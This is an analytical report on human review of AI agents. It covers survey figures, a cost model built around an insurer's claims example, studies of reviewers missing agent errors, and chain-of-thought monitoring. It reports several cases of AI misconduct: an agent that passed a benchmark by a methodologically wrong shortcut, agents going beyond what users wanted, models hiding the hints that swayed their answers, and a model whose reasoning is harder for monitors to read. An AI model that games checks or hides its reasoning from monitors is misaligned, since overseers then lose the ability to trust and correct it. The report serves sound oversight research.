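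For *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), Grafana Labs and the research firm ETR surveyed 300 IT leaders and found that 52% were comfortable with letting AI fix incidents entirely on its own. This figure measures attitudes, not how much work people check by hand. Some of the leaders who were comfortable may still have an engineer approve every fix, and some of the others may work with agents that nobody watches closely.

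### What each percentage is a percentage of

| Source | Figure | Percentage of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynatrace, 2026 report | 69% verified by a human | Agents' decisions, or possibly respondents | Probably estimates by 919 leaders |
| Dynatrace, 2026 report | 47% use human review; 27% record comprehensive logs and traces | Respondents | Choice of validation measures |
| Dynatrace, 2026 report | 44% manually review communication between agents | Respondents | Choice of monitoring methods |
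| Dynatrace, 2026 report | 50% in limited production; 23% in mature integration | Respondents | Choice of several stages |
| Dynatrace, 2025 report | 69% verified by humans | AI-powered decisions of every kind | Apparently estimates by 842 leaders |
| Pan and colleagues | 68% run fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 deployed systems | Developers' answers |
| Pan and colleagues | 74% use human evaluation | 31 deployed systems | Developers' answers, several methods allowed |
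| Anthropic, February 2026 | 73% with some human involvement; 0.8% irreversible | 998,481 tool calls | Classification by Claude |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | About 20%, rising to over 40%, with full automatic approval | Claude Code sessions, by users' experience | Usage data |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 97% approved | Permission requests in Claude Code | Usage data |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 25% begin with permission checks bypassed | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Usage data |
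| Dataiku | 95% lack full visibility; 19% always require agents to show their work | 812 data leaders | Survey answers |
| Cisco | 57% spend more on telemetry than on the infrastructure it monitors | 2,050 IT and engineering staff | Survey answers |

The leaders' 69% and Anthropic's 73% measure different things, so neither confirms the other. The leaders' figure is probably an average of impressions about decisions in large organisations, while Anthropic's describes tool calls through one company's API, many of them in software engineering. Both also count loose forms of human involvement.

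Overall, the evidence suggests that people have some part in up to roughly three-quarters of agents' actions, but it doesn't establish a minimum. Organisations also differ too much for an average to describe any one of them. Among Dynatrace's respondents, 23% build only agents that people supervise, and 13% build only autonomous ones.

The share of actions that a person approves individually must be smaller, because some human involvement is only giving instructions or watching. In the February study, 60% to 80% of Claude Code sessions ran without full automatic approval, depending on the user's experience. Even in those sessions, users could have set rules that let many actions run without being seen, and the default has since changed.

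None of these studies measured what share of decisions a person examined closely enough to judge them. It could be close to the three-quarters or only a few per cent.

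## Why do organisations still check by hand?

If the insurer repaired its records, the clerk could open the full claim file and see which version of the guideline applies. The clerk would still have to judge whether 1,900 euros is a fair settlement for this storm damage, because no trace or lineage graph contains the answer. Missing lineage can therefore explain only part of why people check agents' decisions.

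There are at least five other explanations. Several may apply to the same company, but they lead to different predictions, and different sellers gain from each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who gains if buyers believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor records | Checking falls when a company improves its traces and lineage and changes nothing else | Sellers of observability and lineage tools |
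| No quick test of correctness | People check less where software can test the result | Sellers of evaluation tools |
| Unclear rules on when an agent may act alone | Checking falls once a company sets limits | Consultancies and sellers of software that enforces policies |
| Liability and legal duties | Checking follows legal exposure, even where agents rarely make mistakes | Sellers of compliance software |
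| Product defaults | Checking changes when the maker changes the default setting | Agent makers that want to replace approval requests with automatic checks |
| Deliberate design | Companies keep the check after they have good records and good tests | Agent makers, who can present a weakness as a choice |

Dynatrace and Thoughtworks have different views of human review. Both may be right, but each has a commercial interest in its own view. Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* says human oversight is intentional and here to stay, and that observability supplies the facts that make it effective. A customer who accepted only one of those claims could still want to buy Dynatrace's product. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* says a reviewer with 100,000 outputs approves whatever arrives, and recommends the kind of technical controls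 that a consultancy helps to build.

### Do people check because the records are poor?

Many leaders in Dynatrace's survey named limited visibility as a barrier to progress with agents. But a barrier to launching an agent isn't necessarily a reason to check one that is already running.

Interviews with developers suggest that poor records are not the main reason. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers could follow an agent's actions and reasoning while it worked, but they looked only rarely and briefly. They put their effort into reviewing the finished code, and how closely they read it depended on what it was for. One developer, whose code is part of a larger system, reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that rely on knowing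 exactly how it works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Log quality probably does not explain this difference, since a coding agent presumably keeps the same kind of log for both jobs.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the three researchers do, and the team chose heavy users, so the interviews can't show how common either habit is. They also give some support to the opposite view. Developers found code they hadn't written slow to understand, and felt they had to review all of it again after each fix. A better record of what the agent had changed, and why, might have saved them time.

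### Where software can test the result

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence that people check because they have no quick test. Some of the teams they interviewed build coding agents, and can compile the code and run test suites to see whether it works. Another team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, learns of mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed workflow, and that agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with rigorous automated tests. This fits the prediction, but one team is weak evidence.

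The claims agent has the same problem as the clinicians' agent. If it proposes 1,900 euros for 1,200 euros of damage, no program reports an error. The insurer may find out months later from an audit, or may never find out, since a customer who receives too much has little reason to complain.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes this delay in a theoretical model. The cost of verifying a task is w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t the time until the outcome is known and S the expert's experience. If the insurer has to wait six months instead of three to learn whether a settlement was right, the cost of verifying it doubles. Catalini and colleagues assume this formula rather than estimate it from data. A clerk doesn't read more slowly when feedback is late, but they argue that a company also pays the expert to take responsibility for the outcome, which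 is a bigger burden when the outcome is far off.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that users still verify even agents' code in tedious, manual ways, and that unit tests, which check small parts of a program, scale poorly in practice. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied too heavily on tests, treating a pass as a guarantee of correct code. Most companies also cannot avoid manual checks by testing an agent thoroughly before launch. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, and reliable test coverage costs more than most companies can afford.

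### Rules, liability and defaults

A company that hasn't decided when its agent may act alone can have people check everything or let the agent choose when to ask. The agent's choice may depend heavily on the model behind it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point only at about 91%. Newer models may behave differently, but an insurer that replaced one model with another could still change its clerks' workload without meaning to.

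The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet, so they can explain checking only at companies that are preparing for them. Ordinary liability already applies, and the insurer is responsible for a wrong payment even if an agent proposed it. Anthony Moisant, chief information officer of the job site Indeed, told IT Brew that he doesn't expect accountability to shift to AI. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, companies spend more on verification when they bear more of the cost of failure. The survey by Pan and colleagues is weak evidence against the liability explanation. Of 29 developers who ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first and 17% put compliance and user trust first. But developers may not know what worries their legal department.

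Defaults matter more for individual users than for the insurer, which built the clerk's approval into its own process. Claude Code offers five permission levels, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), but people don't always change such settings. One of the 17 developers interviewed had kept an agent's default mode. Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, while the users and their work stayed largely the same. Comparing approvals before and after the change would therefore show how many approvals the old setting had produced.

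It is hard to tell whether organisations keep human review by design or for the other reasons. Pan and colleagues think that human review may last as a design principle, but they also find that it currently makes up for the lack of good tests. Leaders in Dynatrace's survey expect a long-term "60/40 human-in-the-loop balance" for business applications, which could refer to decisions, projects or effort. The clearest evidence would come from companies that already have good records and quick tests. If they still kept their reviewers, the choice would probably be deliberate.

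### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple rule brings several of these explanations together. A company should check an action before it happens when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the review. For the 1,900-euro payment, suppose that p is 2%, d is 70% and c is 8 euros. If an error means that the insurer should have paid nothing, L is the full 1,900 euros and the expected benefit of a check is:

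0.02 × 0.7 × 1,900 = 26.60 euros

This is more than 8 euros, so the clerk should check. If p is only 0.2%, the benefit falls to 2.66 euros and checking every case isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is p = c / (d × L), or about 0.6%.

The result also depends on what kind of error the insurer expects. If the only likely error is a payment 400 euros above the current limit, the benefit at p = 2% is 5.60 euros, and the check costs more than it saves. L should include fines and the cost of handling complaints, so greater liability justifies more checking.

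DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a similar rule but leave out d. Under their rule, the agent should pass a case to a person when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the person's time. This in effect assumes that reviewers catch every error, and it would lower the insurer's break-even point to 0.42%.

The value of d can also change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive. If a batch of 40 proposals reduces the clerk's d to 20%, the benefit of a review at p = 2% falls to 7.60 euros, which is less than the 8 euros it costs. The insurer might then catch more errors by sending the clerk fewer cases.

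Errors can also spread when an agent builds on its own unchecked work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this to the calculation. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one such action before any spread, and β the strength of the spread. If a review prevents the harm completely, the expected cost per action is:

(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

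This is lowest at a = (c − h) / (2βh), as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, h is a third of c. Without spread, the best policy would be to review nothing. With the spread the example assumes, the best value of a is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions.

People already roughly follow the cost rule. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they checked a chatbot's answers according to the likely consequences of a mistake. The developers who read every line of important code and neglected prototypes were doing much the same.

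### What better records would change

Better records lower c because the clerk finds the evidence faster, and this can increase checking. If c fell from 8 euros to 2, even the payments with an error rate of 0.2% would be worth checking one by one, since the benefit of each check is 2.66 euros. Catalini and colleagues also conclude, in theory, that tamper-evident records of how an agent produced its work allow more of that work to be verified within budget. Records that make errors easier to spot raise d, which also makes more checks worthwhile.

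Better traces may save reviewers little time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each used both an ordinary trace and a version that linked the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to the evidence. With the linked version, the average time per answer fell from 233 to 221 seconds, or 5%, and the time taken to correctly identify a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds. Accuracy barely changed, and participants became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. With so few people, even the differences in time could be due to chance.

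Better records lower L only where the company can undo the action. With lineage, the insurer can find the payments that relied on the withdrawn guideline and ask for the money back. If it expects to recover 80% of a wrong payment, L falls to 380 euros and the benefit of an advance check falls to 5.32 euros, so it could pay first and check later. But if an agent emails a customer's medical file to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure, however good its records are.

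Records can also help the insurer lower p. If lineage shows that an outdated guideline causes most of the errors, engineers can remove it, and the error rate might fall from 2% to 0.2%. This is probably the most promising way for lineage to reduce checking, but it works only if someone fixes the problems that lineage reveals.

Finally, a good record can help a company decide which actions people should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, linked evidence about coding agents' work into a graph and had eight language models use it to find decisions that a user ought to verify. In most settings, the models identified these decisions and located the evidence better than they did with the original material. The experiment didn't measure how much human checking this would save, and a person must still review each flagged case. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026),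 in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose monitoring software flags an agent's handling of a new client. A reviewer must then decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. This takes expertise, and better monitoring could create more of this work.

### Review samples and the rule of three

When errors are rare, a company can check a random sample of decisions in place of all of them. Suppose reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen payments and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be:

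0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The insurer can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly 3/n after n decisions without an error. Reviewing 300 of the insurer's 1,240 claim payments from March would cost 2,400 euros, compared with 9,920 euros for all of them.

The clean sample isn't yet enough to justify ending full checking. It limits p × d, the rate of errors that reviewers find. If that rate were just under 1%, each check of a 1,900-euro payment would still be worth almost 19 euros. Checking every payment stops being worthwhile when p × d is below c/L, or 0.42%. By the rule of three, the insurer would need about 713 payments (3L/c) in a row with no errors found to be confident that the rate is that low.

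The rule of three also depends on several conditions:

- **Reviewers must recognise errors.** If they catch only 70% of them, 300 clean decisions put the true error rate below 1.4%, not 1%. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who worked with a programming agent, participants were often highly confident while they missed defects that caused no visible failure. The insurer could estimate d by adding known errors to the sample.
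- **Conditions must stay the same.** A clean sample from February reveals little about March if version 4 of the guideline takes effect on 1 March. A new model or tool also calls for a new sample.
- **The sample must be random.** A random tenth of all traces would do as a starting point. A store that keeps mainly slow or failed runs would not, because the claims run was neither.

Lineage mainly helps reviewers recognise errors. A reviewer who sees only the proposal and version 3 of the guideline would pass the 1,900-euro payment as correct, but one who also sees when version 4 replaced version 3 can spot the mistake. Without those dates, 300 reviews that found no errors may only show that the reviewers lacked the evidence to find any.

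It also matters how much of each decision they check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) defines the predictive value of a pass as the probability that an item is reliable, given that it passed a partial check. Suppose that each settlement rests on ten facts, that 90% of settlements are entirely correct, and that the others contain one wrong fact. A clerk who checks two facts at random, and never misjudges them, has a 20% chance of finding the wrong one. After a pass, the probability that the settlement is correct is:

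0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 91.8%

The check has raised the insurer's confidence by less than two percentage points. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher. The insurer could, for example, review every large payment thoroughly and check a random sample of the small ones.

### How much can missing lineage explain?

Missing lineage probably makes each check take longer, and it makes full checking harder to replace with samples that companies can trust. It doesn't explain why developers read every line of one program and barely look at another, or why a team with strong automated tests can give its agent more freedom. High stakes and the lack of a quick test explain these differences better, and both would remain even if the records were perfect. There isn't enough evidence to put a percentage on any of these causes.

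None of these studies measured whether teams with lineage check less often than similar teams without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest, but they asked participants to judge every answer, so their experiment couldn't show whether better records lead people to check less often.

An insurer with many claims teams could run the missing test of whether poor records cause hand-checking. It would give lineage to a random half of the teams, keep approval limits and default settings the same for all, and record how many proposals the clerks opened, how long each review took and how many errors got through. If the clerks with lineage checked less without missing more errors, poor records would have been a cause of the checking. If they checked less and missed more, the fuller record might have made them too trusting. They might also check more, because each check had become easier.

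## Does checking by hand catch the errors?

Whether a check is worth doing depends on d, the chance that the reviewer catches an error. The insurer example used an invented d of 70% for the clerk, falling to 20% in a batch of 40. In three recent experiments with people overseeing agents, d was below 70% each time.

| Experiment | What people checked | Errors caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
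| Anthropic, August 2026 | One dangerous command among ordinary permission requests | 143 of 1,053 (14%) | Not given |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Code with a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect | 28 of 71 (39%) | 10.8 minutes if fixed, 5.8 if missed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers from a web-browsing agent | 13 of 24 with each of two displays (54%) | Just under 4 minutes |

For a 1,900-euro payment with a 2% chance of error, an 8-euro review pays for itself only if d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is above 8 / (0.02 × 1,900), or 21%. The insurer would lose money on average at Anthropic's rate but gain at the other two. None of these experiments involved settling claims, so the insurer would have to measure how many errors its own clerks catch.

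### How the reviewers missed them

Anthropic hired professional testers to work in a coding environment built for a study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 86% of the testers approved it. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Since none of their own files were at risk, they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic's checking program, now the default on several plans, blocked 89% of the same commands.

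In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the six contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functionality. In one task, code meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

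In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory tests, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to look it over. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence and didn't realise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, so an auditor will learn little from asking reviewers how sure they were.

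The 54% in the table comes from averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Their participants judged 24 wrong answers with an ordinary trace and 24 with an improved display, and rejected 13 of the 24 in each case. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the improved display only because people using the ordinary trace had also rejected two correct answers.

### Automation bias

Some of the missed errors may be due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of those steps, and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display was used with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to how hard the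 questions were. Still, the result suggests that a tidy account of an agent's process may not make reviewers more critical.

Some reviewers miss errors because they don't know enough to spot them, not because of automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, the insurer might gain more from a clerk who knows how storms damage roofs than from one who has approved thousands of proposals.

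### Volume and a good track record

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. In the experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce this drop, but part of it could also be a difference between people, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

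An agent's recent success may also make people less careful. Some of the functions in *Looks Fine to Me* had an obvious defect that made the tests fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one of these, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. One regular AI user interviewed for the same project said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

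In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that for this reason a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. The reliable agent can still be the better choice, because fewer errors may get through. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and its reviewers relax so much that d falls from 70% to 20%. Out of 10,000 decisions, the number of errors that get through falls from 60 to 16. However, the reviewers now catch 4 errors instead of 140, and the insurer may be paying them as much as before.

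### What a 93% approval rate shows

Users of a coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests, according to an often-cited figure from the same Anthropic article. The article mentions the figure only in passing and gives no sample size or time period. Anthropic's later figure for Claude Code was 97%. Users may have become more careless, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

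Either rate could come from careful or careless people. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 70 are unsafe. One reads everything and refuses exactly those 70. The other refuses 70 at random, which stops about five of the unsafe ones. Both approve 93% of requests. If only ten requests were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and approving 93% would suggest too much caution.

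Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires knowing which requests were unsafe. Anthropic knew this in its experiment because it had planted the dangerous command, so the 14% figure is much better evidence of careless approval than the 93% or 97% figures.

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those checked by a program. But users chose their own settings, so people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

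### The right number from one fly

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology lab where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off.

The lab's normal method is to calculate the two averages for each fly, then average them across the group. The agent skipped the first step. It picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect used that fly's values for all the others. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speeds, so the results fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The scientists at first believed that it had done the task properly, and discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how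 it had got from the goal to the result. Ryo, the lead researcher, called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 4, 6, 8 and 11 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 6, and an agent that uses only the third fly also gets 6. If it picks the first fly next time, it gets 1. Even when the chosen fly matches the average, the result doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a biologist would want to know.

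Comparing the output with the correct answer could not have revealed this fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* claims that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The fly case is a clear example, but one case can't show how common the problem is.

Reading the steps takes time, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to work out which two of the cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them and could still miss a mistake.

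Ryo had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the lines don't rise and fall in opposite directions, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one frame, which can happen if the agent confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

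### Twice the code and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague would normally review. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

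The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

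Reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the year. On that scale, if the percentages refer to the same months, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

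The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It could also mean that the old reviews caught few serious defects, or that automated reviewers made up for the missing human ones.

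Flat revert rates can't show that the code was sound. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. The measure also misses defects that developers fix in other ways and code that works but is hard to maintain. In the claims case, the equivalent of a revert is the insurer reclaiming a payment, so the 1,900-euro payment would have counted as a success for months.

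He and colleagues studied one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets, and developers there chose when to start using the tools. Research on other projects is mixed:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.
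- According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), contributors to open-source projects closed most pull requests written by a person with AI without any explicit review.
- In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people.

He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Reviewers don't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. The larger problem at this company was that they had too much code of any kind to read.

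### Where to place the checks

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Defenders of human oversight can argue that this is a better use of users' attention, but the usage data don't show whether the interruptions prevented errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, experience with agents didn't help participants catch defects.

If the defenders are right, companies should ask for fewer approvals and put them where a person has a real choice to make. One such point is before the agent starts, when a person can review its plan. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, so they seem to engage more with plans, although some may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds. Another point is just before an action that nobody can undo. Interrupting the agent is a poor substitute for approval there, because it works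 only if someone is watching and the run lasts long enough, and the claims run takes only eight seconds.

A program can do the routine checks in between, but it makes mistakes too. When Anthropic tested its program on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the program missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic doesn't recommend the program as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

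The insurer could sensibly divide the checks between a program and the clerk according to the kind of question. A program can check whether a guideline's version has expired, and will do so as reliably on the fortieth proposal as on the first. The clerk would judge whether 1,900 euros is a fair price for the damage.

### The clerk's 40 approvals

The one-line summary left out the guideline's version, which is enough to explain the error. Automation bias and approval fatigue are also reasonable suspicions. At just under four minutes each, 40 careful reviews would take about two and a half hours, and the batch approval suggests that the clerk spent much less.

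Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight. The table applies them to the clerk.

| Condition | Meaning | What the clerk would need |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | To know that the agent can retrieve a withdrawn guideline |
| Observation | Seeing enough of the agent's steps, sources and assumptions | The guideline's version and dates next to the proposed amount |
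| Control | Setting limits on what the agent may use and do | A way to restrict the agent to guidelines in force, or a colleague who can |
| Intervention | Stopping or correcting the agent in time | A way to hold one proposal without delaying the other 39 |

Intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh find that agent makers tend to provide it first because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. The insurer's approval screen has the same weakness, and it leaves the clerk in what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", where a person is better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

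Adding the version and dates to the screen would make the error visible, but the clerk might still miss it. Suppose two of the 40 proposals rely on the old guideline and exceed the new limit. If the clerk catches 14% of such errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the chance of missing both is 0.86², or about 74%. If the clerk catches 54%, the chance is still about 21%.

The insurer would do better to have a program hold every proposal that relies on a withdrawn guideline. If all 52 affected payments were among the 1,240 made in March, the program would hold one or two proposals in a typical batch of 40. The clerk could spend four minutes on each and use some of the remaining time to read a few others in full, in case the agent has made a mistake that nobody thought to program a check for.

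## Can a record show why an agent acted?

A program that holds proposals based on a withdrawn guideline can prevent the next mistake, but somebody will still ask why the agent proposed 1,900 euros for the payment of 3 March. "Why" can mean at least three things here, and a log is more useful for answering some of them than others.

| Meaning of "why" | Question in the claims case | What a log can establish |
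|---|---|---|
| The rule that permitted the action | Did a guideline in force allow 1,900 euros? | The answer, if the insurer also kept the guideline's dates |
| The inputs that influenced the decision | Did the limit in version 3 affect the figure? | Only that version 3 was in the prompt |
| The computation that produced the decision | How did the model get from the prompt to 1,900 euros? | Little beyond the model's version, the prompt and the output |

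The insurer only has to compare documents to check the payment against the rule. The payment exceeded the limit in force on 3 March, whatever happened inside the model, and a finding like this is enough to settle many disputes.

Nobody could read a model's reasons off a record of its computation, because the model produces each token through a vast number of multiplications and additions. People therefore turn to its chain of thought, the text in which it states its reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that they are wrong to trust this text as a way to interpret the model. It estimates that about a quarter of recent research papers using chain of thought treat it that way. Among medical papers, the share was 16 out of 42.

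### How hint experiments work

Stated reasoning is faithful if it mentions the factors that really affected the answer. Normally nobody knows what those factors were, so researchers plant one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that anyone can download, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers the question as it stands.
2. The model answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint attributes that option to a Stanford professor, and another claims that the model chose it in an earlier conversation.
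3. If the model switches to the hinted option, Young counts the answer as influenced.
4. For influenced answers only, another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers counted as influenced may be ones where the model switched to the hinted option by chance.

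The best-known results are from 2025 and concern older models. As Young recounts, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

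Young's own rates are higher. Of 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, 69.7% came with reasoning that acknowledged it, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young puts the difference down to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of judging the same answers gave 82.6% overall and raised one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. An insurer can't treat any of these percentages as the chance that a particular text is faithful.

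Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 54% of those from the professor and 36% of those about an earlier answer. The last two kinds are closer to what an agent would see in office work. If the claim file contains a note that a senior adjuster considers 1,900 euros fair, the agent might follow it and give other reasons.

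Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words indicating the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may omit the hint simply because nobody asked for sources. Either way, a company that stores only its agents' final messages loses most of these mentions.

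### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, and reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the task and Astra's reasoning, but not its actions or answer. The second model must then infer something about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted change affected the answer. It did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

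OpenAI attributes most of the gap to reasoning that was very short or empty. The gap largely closed where Astra wrote more, but it remained in two sets of tests, one of them on health questions. There the planted change shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning contained an "independent-looking rationale". In the claims case, the equivalent would be a text that justifies 1,900 euros by the repair invoice alone, although the guideline's limit had affected the figure. An auditor reading it would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

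OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A record of that run would contain readable reasoning that had no bearing on the answer.

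OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and nobody gives a claims agent such an instruction. A model's control over its text also doesn't necessarily make that text worse evidence. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the kind of instruction and the kind of test. An auditor should worry more about the short and empty reasoning, because it appeared even when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

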